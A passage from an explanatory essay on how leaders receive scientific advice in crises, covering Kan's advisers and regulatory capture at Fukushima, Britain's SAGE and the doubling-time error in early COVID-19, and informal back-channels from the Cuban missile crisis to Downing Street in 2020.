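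Kan then turned to universities and his personal contacts. On 16 March he appointed Toshiso Kosako, a radiation specialist at the University of Tokyo, as a special adviser, and by the end of the month had added five others. One was Yasushi Hibino, a friend from his student days, and two were nuclear engineers from the Tokyo Institute of Technology, where Kan had studied. Another, Noboru Yamaguchi, specialised in national security.

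These advisers did not work for TEPCO or NISA, which made them better placed to criticise both. Recommendations from Kosako's team soon led the education ministry to expand radiation monitoring on land and at sea. But most of the advisers were appointed after the worst releases, and they still depended largely on official data. Kan had also picked several of them because he knew them or their university, which made them easier for him to trust but was weak evidence of their skill.

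Kan or Hosono also asked Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, how bad the accident could become. Kondo answered on 25 March. According to BMK, an Austrian government ministry, his central assumption was that the pool of used fuel in Unit 4 would dry out and catch fire. The government might then have to remove everyone within 170 kilometres and help anyone within 250 kilometres who chose to leave, The Japan Times reported in *Tokyo exodus nuke reports worst scenario* (2012). The larger circle included Tokyo and its suburbs, where about 35 million people lived.

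Kondo's study was a planning exercise rather than a forecast. He later called the scenario "total fiction" and said he wanted to work out how to keep the crisis from escalating, according to The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012). He also estimated that the authorities would have had a week or two to widen the zone, as the Daily Herald's *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy* reported. This estimate was probably the most useful part for Kan, because it meant he did not have to order an almost unmanageable evacuation of Tokyo as a precaution while workers could still refill the pool.

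The government kept the study secret and treated it as Kondo's personal document, according to government sources quoted in Common Dreams' *Japanese Govt Kept Secret Worst Case Scenario Post Fukushima* (2012). Fear of panic is an understandable reason for delay, but secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the study's assumptions. Quintana notes that the nuclear task force chaired by Kan kept no minutes, which made it harder to establish later who had given what advice.

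Kosako resigned at the end of April and wept at his press conference. He objected to a government decision that allowed schoolchildren in Fukushima to receive up to 20 millisieverts of radiation a year, and complained that officials were improvising and ignoring their own rules. The government replied that the limit was within international guidelines for the aftermath of an accident and that most children would receive much less. As a personal adviser, Kosako had direct access to Kan's office but no formal power to make anyone answer his objections before the decision, and he made the dispute public by resigning.

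### A regulator that asked the operator

NAIIC traced the poor advice of March 2011 to a relationship between NISA and TEPCO that had developed over many years, which it called regulatory capture. The case also fits the broader idea of advisor capture, because NISA was supposed to check TEPCO's judgment but had largely adopted it.

The commission had documents to support this. When preparing new rules, regulators asked the power companies what they wanted. The regulators also told the companies that they didn't need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, and then asked them to write the justification. NISA handed over the evidence for this only after the commission used parliament's legal powers to demand it.

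The same thing happened with physical defences. TEPCO and NISA had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power, but NISA never ordered a remedy. TEPCO was due to finish checking the plant against stricter earthquake standards in 2009. It postponed the deadline to January 2016 on its own authority, and had not reinforced Units 1 to 3 by the time of the accident. NISA also failed to pass on American precautions against terrorist attacks. NAIIC thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

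Money and legal risk explain much of TEPCO's behaviour. New rules might have forced it to shut reactors down for repairs or strengthened the case of people suing it. The power companies lobbied against such rules through their trade association. NISA had its own reason not to impose them, because its parent ministry promoted nuclear power and officials had repeatedly assured the public that the plants were safe. The commission also blamed NISA's lack of expertise, which made it rely on the industry's knowledge.

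This helps explain why Terasaka had so little to tell Kan. A regulator that had made companies prepare for a total loss of power would have had its own engineers study what would follow one. The commission did not prove that a more independent NISA would have given better advice that evening. Even excellent engineers would have lacked readings from the plant, but they could have told Kan that the eight-hour battery estimate would not hold if the batteries were under water.

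### What the inquiries made of Kan

The journalist Yoichi Funabashi organised a private investigation, usually called the independent inquiry, which published its findings in early 2012. Its organisers described it as an investigation of the crisis more than of the accident, according to International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), so it concentrated on leadership and national security. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Officials feared evacuation of Tokyo after 2011 tsunami* recounts the inquiry's finding that Kan's advisers had discussed evacuating Tokyo while his staff assured the public that the situation was under control.

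The independent inquiry criticised Kan for managing details himself but credited him for confronting TEPCO on 15 March, which Funabashi said had saved Japan. The government inquiry, which had TEPCO's video recordings and its executives' testimony, left open whether the company had intended a full withdrawal. TEPCO's leaders had declined to speak to Funabashi's investigators, who heard much more from the politicians' side. The government inquiry therefore had better evidence on this point, and the claim that Kan prevented the abandonment of the plant is doubtful.

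ICANPS found that Kan's other interventions usually made little difference, because Yoshida had already decided to do what the prime minister's office suggested. On several occasions, though, Yoshida and his headquarters disagreed with the office's advice but gave it priority anyway, including in decisions about lowering the pressure in Unit 2 and which water to use in Unit 3. These cases are stronger evidence against Kan's office than the flight, because people with less information were influencing the work of engineers at the reactors.

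Kan's defenders can reasonably say that he intervened because the official system had failed. NAIIC partly accepted this, writing that TEPCO might have prevented the distrust by explaining the situation openly from the start. But it also thought that Kan's attention to the reactors distracted him from his main job of protecting the public. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, the inquiries' sponsors suspected one another of bias, yet their reports largely agree on the basic failures and differ more over how harshly to judge the people involved.

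### Twenty kilometres or fifty miles

Foreign governments had to advise their own citizens in Japan, which produced an unplanned comparison of three assessments of the same accident.

| Government | Advice in mid-March | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Evacuate within 20 km; stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | Emergency guidelines, reports from the plant, time needed to move people |
| United States | Stay at least 50 miles (80 km) away | A computer model with severe damage to reactors and fuel pools |
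| Britain | No health reason to leave areas outside Japan's zone | A reasonable worst case of a meltdown and explosion, with wind towards Tokyo |

Japan based its first evacuation zone, of 3 kilometres, on international guidance and its own drills. Officials feared that a larger zone would cause traffic jams and trap the people closest to the plant. On 15 March ministers considered evacuating everyone within 30 kilometres. Moving the additional 150,000 people would have taken several days, and a large release might have exposed them on the road. Madarame had advised the day before that people between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant should stay indoors instead. Evacuation was itself dangerous. NAIIC counted 60 hospital and nursing home patients who died that month from complications of the evacuation.

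The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended its 50-mile distance on 16 March. American guidelines call for evacuation when people might receive more than 10 millisieverts, and the model projected doses of that size far beyond Japan's zone. The commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress the same day that there was no water in the Unit 4 fuel pool. The pool still held water, and later inspections found its fuel largely undamaged. His inference was plausible because Unit 4's building had exploded the day before although its reactor contained no fuel, and overheated fuel in a dry pool could have produced the hydrogen that exploded. The hydrogen had actually flowed back from Unit 3 through shared pipes.

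Britain's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, drew on the expert committee SAGE. On 15 March he told the British embassy in Tokyo that an explosion after a meltdown might throw radioactive material about 500 metres into the air, far lower than the fire at Chernobyl had sent it. He said serious danger would stay within about 30 kilometres of the plant, and that people in Tokyo could protect themselves by staying indoors even if the wind blew towards the city. Two days later the Foreign Office advised Britons to keep 80 kilometres away, in line with the American advice. Beddington's assessment had not changed, so the new British advice was not independent support for the American distance.

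Beddington was right about Tokyo, and the American assumption about the pool was wrong. But Beddington and the Japanese government both underestimated the danger to the north-west. On the evening of 15 March a monitoring car in Namie, outside the 20-kilometre zone, measured 330 microsieverts an hour. At that rate a person outdoors would reach the American evacuation threshold in

$$\frac{10{,}000 \text{ microsieverts}}{330 \text{ microsieverts an hour}} \approx 30 \text{ hours}$$

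The government did not order people to leave the worst of these areas, including the village of Iitate, until April. The evacuation distance that Washington recommended would have covered them, but it would also have covered cities that never needed to evacuate. Washington could be that cautious because it was advising a small number of foreigners who could easily leave, whereas Kan would have had to find transport and beds for about two million people.

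The most useful American contribution was a set of radiation maps. US aircraft surveyed the area around the plant from 17 to 20 March, using their own instruments and no help from TEPCO. NISA began receiving the maps on 18 March, but ICANPS could not establish whether NISA's leaders saw them. Madarame's commission, which Edano had put in charge of evaluating radiation data, did not have the maps until the education ministry noticed on 21 March that it lacked them and asked the foreign ministry to send them.

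## Standing scientific committees and their models: Britain in early COVID-19

Naoto Kan had to find scientists he trusted while the reactors at Fukushima were melting. Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, already had a system for getting scientific advice when a new coronavirus began to spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan. SAGE, the committee that had helped Britain judge the danger from Fukushima, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. Its scientists included some of the world's leading epidemiologists. Unlike the engineers at Chernobyl and Fukushima, they were not assessing the failure of something they had built or run.

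The scientists' advice was still late. For much of March they thought cases were doubling about every five days, when they were doubling about every three. Johnson ordered a national lockdown on 23 March. A public inquiry has since concluded that he should have done so a week earlier. The scientists mostly agreed with one another, and their advice suited the government, so few people had a reason to look for the mistake.

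### From a modeller to the prime minister

SAGE has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser, who in 2020 was Patrick Vallance, convenes it for each emergency and invites the scientists who seem most relevant to the next meeting. Because COVID-19 was a health emergency, Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it. Two of the groups that supplied SAGE with evidence exist between crises: NERVTAG, which advises on new respiratory viruses, and SPI-M, a group of academics who model epidemics. In an emergency, SPI-M's operational subgroup, SPI-M-O, works for SAGE.

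The fullest account of the procedure comes from Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report on political decisions by the judge who chairs the public inquiry. In early 2020 a question usually went through five steps:

1. Officials who served COBR, the government's crisis meeting, sent SAGE a question.
2. Teams at several universities ran their models, compared the results at SPI-M-O and agreed on a statement.
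3. SAGE discussed the statement along with evidence from other fields. Officials could attend as observers, but only to ask questions or clarify a point.
4. A secretariat wrote minutes that gave a single consensus view, and Vallance and Whitty approved them.
5. Vallance and Whitty briefed COBR and the prime minister.

The prime minister traditionally, though not always, chairs COBR. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, told Parliament that the real decisions often happened in informal meetings in Downing Street (Birch 2021, *Science and policy in extremis*). In both settings, Johnson heard SAGE's conclusions from Vallance and Whitty, though outsiders also reached Downing Street privately. They were careful not to tell SAGE what ministers had discussed, which protected the scientists from political pressure but left them guessing what the government wanted. James Rubin, who chaired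 the behavioural science subgroup, said its advice often seemed to vanish "into a black hole".

SAGE presents a consensus because a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic recommended giving ministers one rounded statement of the science. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching agreement took at most two extra days. Hallett thought the delay worthwhile, although cases that double every three days grow by almost 60% in two days. The secretariat left minority opinions out of the minutes and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought this gave ministers too few options and an impression of groupthink. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) replied that the process did not require anyone to suppress dissent, and that many participants had described robust debate.

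Whitty's deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, defended the consensus method better, arguing that a prime minister given a range of opinions would ask the advisers which to believe and end up with one person's view. That is a good reason not to send a leader five rival papers, but it doesn't justify leaving out how sure the group is and what it disagrees about. Hallett judged the method effective on balance, but recommended that future minutes state the group's confidence and explain the main uncertainties.

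### Planning for one large wave

SAGE's early work centred on a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible scenario meant for planning rather than forecasting. Officials had adapted it from an existing plan for pandemic influenza. In this scenario, the virus infected 80% of the population and killed 1% of those infected, causing about 520,000 extra deaths within three months. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports Hallett's finding that all four governments in the United Kingdom knew of the scenario. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports Medley's evidence that by February it was clear the National Health Service (NHS) would be overwhelmed.

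Birch points out that the scenario was very pessimistic in some ways and surprisingly optimistic in others. An early March draft assumed that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive in time. SAGE also expected only half of households to comply with quarantine, and a single period of restrictions lasting about three or four months. But the same draft assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at first, so that cases would double every four to six days. That was towards the low end of published estimates of the number infected by each person. One study in *The Lancet* had estimated 2.7, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had estimated between 4.7 and 6.6. SAGE also assumed that surveillance would reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak.

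Together, these assumptions made waiting look sensible. If Britain suppressed the virus completely in spring and then lifted the restrictions, most people would still be vulnerable, and a second wave would arrive in autumn or winter, when hospitals are busiest. SAGE therefore preferred to slow the first wave without stopping it. On 5 March it supported isolating people with symptoms and their households and, about two weeks later, separating older and vulnerable people from others. It did not recommend closing schools or businesses. Vallance has strongly denied that Britain pursued herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an epidemic shrinks. Birch replies that the plan nonetheless relied on widespread infection to prevent the second wave, and SAGE's sketch of the expected waves supports him.

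Birch objects that a plan for the worst case can be a bad plan for a milder one. If a vaccine or effective contact tracing might arrive within a year or so, it makes sense to suppress the virus and wait. SAGE had assumed that neither would, so preparing for the worst case did not prepare the government for a better one.

By early March the virus was spreading widely. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, reported that there was likely sustained transmission in the UK. Containment had failed by 12 March, but SAGE's experts did not advise a change of policy because they did not know how far the virus had spread. Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* reports that the inquiry also found that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment.

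### Three days or six

The doubling time is the number of days in which cases double. If it is *d* days, then over *t* days cases multiply by

$$2^{t/d}$$

Over 14 days, a six-day doubling time and a three-day doubling time give

$$2^{14/6} \approx 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{14/3} \approx 25$$

In two weeks, a thousand cases become about 5,000 if they double every six days and about 25,000 if they double every three. The modellers expected new restrictions to take two to three weeks to reduce admissions to intensive care, so hospitals would face at least another fortnight of growth whatever Johnson decided.

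On 18 March Whitty sent Johnson a paper called *Protecting London* (in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of London's 800 intensive care beds, so three doublings would fill them. Whitty assumed that numbers were doubling every five to six days, and calculated that the beds would be full in 15 days. At three days per doubling, they would be full in nine.

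Two days later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) gave a much shorter doubling time of three to five days for intensive care cases. It said London would very likely run out of capacity by the end of the month even if the government acted that day. By 23 March, the estimate in *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) was three to four days.

Retrospective modelling supports the shorter doubling time. Birch cites estimates that 20,000 to 28,000 people in England had caught the virus by 2 March, and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March. These estimates imply that total infections doubled between six and seven times in 21 days, or once every three to three and a half days.

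Britain could test few people, so the case counts missed most infections and hid how fast the virus was spreading. Freedman (2020), in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19*, adds that families returning from half-term holidays in Italy and Spain started outbreaks all over the country, and that the data took time to catch up. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that on 12 March the official count was only 590 cases and 10 deaths, and that people could not conceive how quickly such small numbers would become very large.

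Accounts differ on when SAGE corrected its estimate of the doubling time. A blogger at julesandjames (2023) wrote to the inquiry that Vallance's evidence on the doubling time did not match the documents of March 2020. In a separate post, julesandjames dated SAGE's correction to 23 March. Whitty's paper is more consistent with that date than with a correction by 16 March, though SPI-M-O had clearly begun to revise its estimate by 20 March.

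Johnson was badly placed to catch the error himself. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his diary that the prime minister had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". A leader who understood them would still have received the wrong estimate on 18 March, but could have asked how soon the beds would fill if that estimate were too long by half.

### Report 9

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist on SAGE, led a modelling team at Imperial College London. Its ninth report on the pandemic, known as Report 9, reached SAGE on 13 March, and the team published it three days later. Report 9 compared mitigation, which meant slowing the epidemic as SAGE had advised, with suppression, which meant reducing cases to a low level and keeping them there. It projected that under mitigation the need for critical care beds would be at least eight times the supply. Suppression could avoid this, but the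 government would have to close schools and restrict social contact for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more. Report 9 called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time".

Freedman and Birch explain the effect of the report differently. Freedman thinks it showed that Britain was further into the epidemic than SAGE had assumed. Birch points out that SAGE had expected since late February that demand for beds would exceed supply. He thinks the report's new idea was repeated closures until a vaccine was ready, which SAGE had never seriously considered. Birch's explanation fits the change of strategy better, while Freedman's fits the rush that followed as the intensive care figures came in.

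On 16 March SPI-M-O recommended suppression "as soon as practical, at least in the first instance". SAGE advised more social distancing, and that day the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and to isolate if anyone in their household had symptoms. On 18 March SAGE supported closing schools, and they closed on the 20th. Three days later Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

SAGE had come close to this much earlier. On 25 February it noted that strict measures in Wuhan, Hong Kong and Singapore had reduced the number of people each patient infected to about one. John Edmunds, another modeller, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he could not tell whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers, meanwhile, were waiting for scientific advice. Anthony Costello, a professor of global health, complained that officials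 had asked SPI-M to model only ways of slowing the virus, according to NHS Providers' *Covid 19 public inquiry module 2 week 3*.

### The inquiry's verdict and the 23,000 deaths

Hallett published the Module 2 report, her findings on political decisions, in November 2025. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the response as "too little, too late". All four governments failed to appreciate the threat, partly because the health department gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* quotes her finding that decision-makers failed to assume that people without symptoms could spread the virus, so they did not realise how much of the spread they were missing. Hallett rejected the claim that the lockdown was wrong, because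 by 23 March the governments had clear advice that they needed one. But she thought earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary.

Hallett was gentler with the scientists, finding that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under great pressure and needed no fundamental change. But she also found that it had no systematic way of choosing a varied group of experts, and that more diverse members might have challenged orthodox thinking. These findings are a little hard to reconcile with the first half of March, when SAGE advised against the strategy it adopted a few days later.

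The inquiry's best-known figure, from modelling by Ferguson's team, is that locking down on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of first-wave deaths. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the inquiry had treated speculative modelling as historical fact. Heneghan was not a neutral critic, since he had been one of the dissenting scientists Johnson heard at a meeting in September 2020.

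But the official statistics regulator also had concerns, which are harder to dismiss. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of 19 February 2026, Humpherson pointed out that the modellers had brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March by a week. If Johnson had ordered the lockdown on 16 March, without a week of voluntary measures before it, he would presumably have saved fewer people than the model suggests. Connah replied for the inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that the inquiry's summary should not have said modelling had "established" the figure, but added that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

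Connah is probably right about that. When cases double every three or four days, a week's delay means roughly four times as many infections, so an earlier lockdown would very likely have reduced deaths, even if 23,000 is the wrong number. A broader objection is that lockdowns also cause deaths. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that large economic shocks have shortened lives in the past, and that the restrictions cost far more per year of life saved than the £30,000 Britain usually allows for a new drug. This bears on whether lockdown was worth it, a question the 23,000 figure was not meant to settle. The argument also depends heavily on how the economy would have fared if the virus had spread unchecked, which the Treasury told the inquiry it could not model.

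Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) also complained in *The TTE Statement on the Inquiry's report* that Hallett did not explore why officials and advisers had accepted wrong assumptions so uncritically. Lawrence Freedman had suggested a reason in the summer of 2020.

### Welcome advice and hard questions

Freedman, a historian of war, had served on the official inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He argues that because nobody challenges welcome advice, it can be just as dangerous as unwelcome advice. Before the war, Britain's intelligence committee wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Ministers did not invent this conclusion, and the inquiry found no evidence that they had manipulated the committee. But in July 2002 the government asked the committee how Iraq might use such weapons in a war, a question that assumed Iraq had them.

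He sees a similar problem in early 2020. A lockdown would do enormous economic damage, so ministers were happy to hear that they could wait. In late February SAGE wrote that whether to start with strict or mild measures was a "political decision". Within days it recommended starting with mild ones, largely because it doubted that the public would tolerate anything stricter for long. Politicians were at least as qualified to judge what voters would tolerate. By mid-March the public was frightened and could see other countries closing down. SAGE's behavioural scientists warned on 13 March that some people would lose trust if Britain neither adopted the same measures nor explained why not.

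Ministers could have asked about this, and about who was protecting care homes, without understanding any epidemiology. Ferguson said the modellers had assumed, in line with government policy, that the homes would be shielded from infection. About half of the deaths appeared to have occurred in care homes.

Freedman therefore wants ministers and scientists to work together from the start. Edmunds' later evidence strongly supports him, because ministers could have told the modellers in one conversation that a lockdown was worth studying. Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, also complained that her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly. The obvious danger is political interference. Cummings' attendance at four of SAGE's early meetings caused an outcry, although the minutes suggest he played a minor role.

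Better evidence of that danger comes from later in the year. In the summer of 2020 officials drew up a new worst case that ministers had to agree to. It assumed that unspecified government measures in mid-September would stop infections from rising. The government did not take effective measures, and infections rose. Birch reasonably concludes that politicians should tell modellers what they are willing to do, but should have no say in estimating how well it will work.

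### Where advice becomes a decision

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes normatively light advice, which sets out what would probably happen under each option without endorsing any, from normatively heavy advice, which recommends one. Ferguson told Parliament in March 2020 that SAGE gave only the light kind, but in its minutes of 5 March SAGE wrote that "the science supports" a particular set of measures, which is at least close to a recommendation.

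The phrase "following the science" hides a choice about values. Whether to close schools depends on how fast the virus spreads and on how much harm to children's education is acceptable to keep hospitals working. Birch calls this a mixed judgment. When scientists make it, ministers can say they merely followed the advice, and nobody whom voters can remove is responsible for the choice. Ministers often used this defence in 2020. Some version of the phrase came up at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Whitty and Vallance both disliked it in hindsight.

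In normal times, Birch thinks, scientists should avoid heavy advice. He makes an exception for a grave emergency in which three things are true:

- The advisers have good reason to believe that one action is the best way to avert a catastrophe.
- A neutral list of options would not reliably lead the government to take it.
- The catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh the loss of accountability.

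He thinks all three held on 16 March, when SPI-M-O recommended suppression, and again that autumn. On 21 September SAGE gave the government a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown. A single clear recommendation would have been harder to evade than this list, from which the government adopted only the advice to work from home. Johnson announced a second national lockdown at the end of October.

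The first condition is the difficulty, because SAGE also thought it had good reasons on 5 March, when it recommended the milder plan. Birch replies that its belief was not justified, because it had considered too few options. That seems correct, but the advisers could not have known it at the time, so the rule does little to protect them from being confidently wrong. Birch's more useful proposal is that advisers who recommend one course should also tell the leader the circumstances in which he or she would regret it. On 5 March SAGE would have had to write that its plan could lead to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths if a vaccine arrived or if people complied better than expected. The prime minister struggled with graphs, but he could have asked about a written warning like this.

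### How twenty advisers can count as two

More than 350 people contributed to SAGE's work over two years, and one modeller claimed in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that no other country had used as many modelling groups. Yet SAGE as a whole underestimated how fast the epidemic was spreading. Goldman's argument about experts who follow one another explains part of this, and basic statistics show how large the effect can be.

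Suppose *n* equally accurate advisers each estimate the same quantity, such as the doubling time, and a leader takes the average. Let σ² be the variance of each adviser's error, a measure of how far the estimates tend to miss. Let *r* be the correlation between any two advisers' errors. If *r* is 0, one adviser's mistake gives no clue to another's, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of the average is

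$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

With *m* fully independent advisers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For 20 advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 20 divided by 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | What 20 advisers count as | Most that any number could count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | No limit |
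| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand advisers would be slightly less useful than two people whose errors were independent.

Nobody has measured this correlation for SAGE, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The formula also applies only to people answering the same question, so it does not capture the different knowledge that a virologist and a psychologist bring to a committee. But the modellers who estimated the doubling time were likely to make similar mistakes, because they all relied on sparse data from the same limited testing. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, told the inquiry that teams from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, and that this made its advice less robust. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to pick scientists who were already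 known.

Johnson's two briefers could not give him much independent advice either, because both had chaired the same meetings. The chief medical officer's office told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that he and Vallance had not differed significantly over when to lock down. If that is right, Johnson gained little by hearing from both.

Hallett recommended a register of experts, open to applications from across the country, so that SAGE would depend less on familiar names. This should help if the new people bring different data and methods. The modellers, for instance, revised the doubling time after they looked at intensive care patients, whom hospitals could count even when few people had been tested. Whitty warned that a much larger committee would leave less time for debate, and the formula suggests that size alone would add almost nothing.

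### New committees, and a country without one

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy, so four UK governments faced the same epidemic. Hallett notes in *Module 2 Report* that this let her inquiry compare their choices. The three devolved governments each set up their own scientific group that spring. Sturgeon wanted advice that fitted Scottish conditions and a group her ministers could question. The Welsh group interpreted SAGE's papers for Wales, where officials had been estimating the effects by taking about 5% of the UK figures. Northern Ireland had no such group until 27 April, partly because the scientist who founded it had been ill for several weeks.

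These groups made SAGE's advice more useful locally, but they came too late to offer a second opinion in early March, when it mattered most. They also relied heavily on SAGE's work at first, and all four governments made much the same mistake.

Many other countries added social and economic advisory groups once the damage had spread beyond hospitals, according to speakers at the OECD's 2022 workshop. Britain never created an economic counterpart to SAGE and relied on the Treasury instead. The Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that the department had no estimate of how many jobs would be lost with or without a lockdown.

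Sweden had less need for a new committee because it already had a Public Health Agency with its own epidemiologists. Swedish agencies are also unusually independent of ministers, who by law and custom leave much of the technical judgment to them. The state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, recommended fairly modest restrictions, and the government largely followed the agency. Freedman wrote that summer that Sweden had suffered more deaths than its more cautious neighbours but less economic damage. Johnson later invited Tegnell to the same September meeting as Heneghan, so Sweden's official approach served as a dissenting view in London.

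Freedman's other comparisons suggest that it matters whether a leader can use scientific advice as well as whether it is available. He thought Germany benefited from a chancellor, Angela Merkel, who understood the science, while in the United States the government's best experts tried to hide their dismay at the president's remarks about treatments. These are brief impressions from the first months of the pandemic, and the countries differed in many other ways. Britain and Sweden both relied heavily on their official scientists, yet by the end of March Britain had closed its schools and ordered people to stay at home, while Sweden had kept most of its schools open.

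## Informal back-channels to the leader

In March 2020 Boris Johnson heard SAGE's conclusions from Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, but he also heard from people his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had consulted privately. Naoto Kan had also sought informal advice during the Fukushima crisis, when he brought in a friend from his student days.

People use back-channels to negotiate with an adversary, to correct an official view, or to promote an interest or a favourite theory. A leader needs to know the purpose in order to know what to check, such as whether a negotiator speaks for someone with power or whether a person who disputes the official science is right.

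### Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador

On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone in his office. Hours earlier a missile had brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy warned that American aircraft would soon start shooting back, and asked the Soviet Union to commit by the next day to removing its missiles from the island.

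In return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, the United States would lift its blockade and promise not to invade. Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey, which Moscow also wanted removed. According to Dobrynin's (1962) *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty but would need four or five months. Kennedy added that the president could say nothing in public because a unilateral withdrawal would tear NATO apart. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

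The two men left conflicting records. Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, wrote that he had ruled out any deal over Turkey. Someone crossed out by hand the sentence in which he mentioned four or five months. Dobrynin's version is more convincing, partly because he reported it the same night. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), he added that on 30 October Kennedy confirmed the understanding but would not put it in writing. The secrecy made the offer possible but left historians unsure for years about what the president had conceded.

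The meeting settled what each leader would accept. It gave President Kennedy no technical evidence about the missiles, but he didn't need any because he had the U-2 photographs. In *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy recalled Dobrynin telling him some six weeks earlier that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba. This was false, and Moscow had apparently not told its ambassador about them. When Dobrynin complained about the American flights on 27 October, Robert Kennedy replied that without them Washington would still believe what Dobrynin and Khrushchev had said.

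### The whiteboard in Downing Street

Cummings had no scientific training, so he relied on people who had it. Ben Warner, a physicist turned data scientist, joined Downing Street as a special adviser in December 2019. Warner (2023) recalls in *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* that nobody else there specialised in science, data or analysis. He began observing SAGE meetings on 13 February.

Warner's main contribution was to compare two sets of official figures. A 6 March paper by Neil Ferguson forecast how many hospital beds patients would need under the measures the government was considering, and NHS slides showed how many beds there were. Warner, his brother Marc and the epidemiologist Laura Pimpin concluded that even under the best combination of those measures, hospitals would be full within a month and 200,000 beds short at the peak.

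He also noticed that the reasonable worst case wrongly used the same 1% death rate however many people fell ill at once. If the hospitals were full, patients who could have survived would die too. Warner and his colleagues assumed that the death rate would then double, raising the official figure of about 520,000 deaths to more than a million.

Marc Warner ran Faculty, a company helping the NHS collect its data. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a printed briefing in early March gave the doubling time as six or seven days when the data showed two or three. On 7 March he wrote that the official plan depended on a vaccine being years away, and that if one came sooner, it might be better to hold the virus back and wait for it. Birch later made much the same criticism of SAGE.

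On 14 March Cummings emailed Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician he had known for years, and asked him to endorse or challenge the government's policy. Gowers explained his reasoning to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Letting the virus spread until most people were immune would cost far too many lives, so Britain would have to lock down at some point. It should therefore do so at once, while there were few cases, because a later lockdown would also have to last longer. Suppose cases double every *d* days before a lockdown and halve every *h* days during it. Waiting *t* days multiplies the cases by 2 to the power *t/d*, and bringing them back down takes an extra

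$$t \times \frac{h}{d} \text{ days of lockdown}$$

If cases double every three days and would halve every twelve under lockdown, delaying the lockdown by a week makes it four weeks longer. Gowers therefore thought it was a mistake to wait until the NHS could only just cope, though he believed many people favoured waiting at the time. His argument is sound if a lockdown is unavoidable, but it doesn't address SAGE's worry that the virus would return when the restrictions ended.

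The evidence about Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is thinner. He and Gowers joined SAGE's meeting on 18 March at Cummings' request. Gowers, who was on the telephone and felt unwelcome, hardly spoke. He remembered Hassabis making most of the points he would have made.

### How much the outsiders changed

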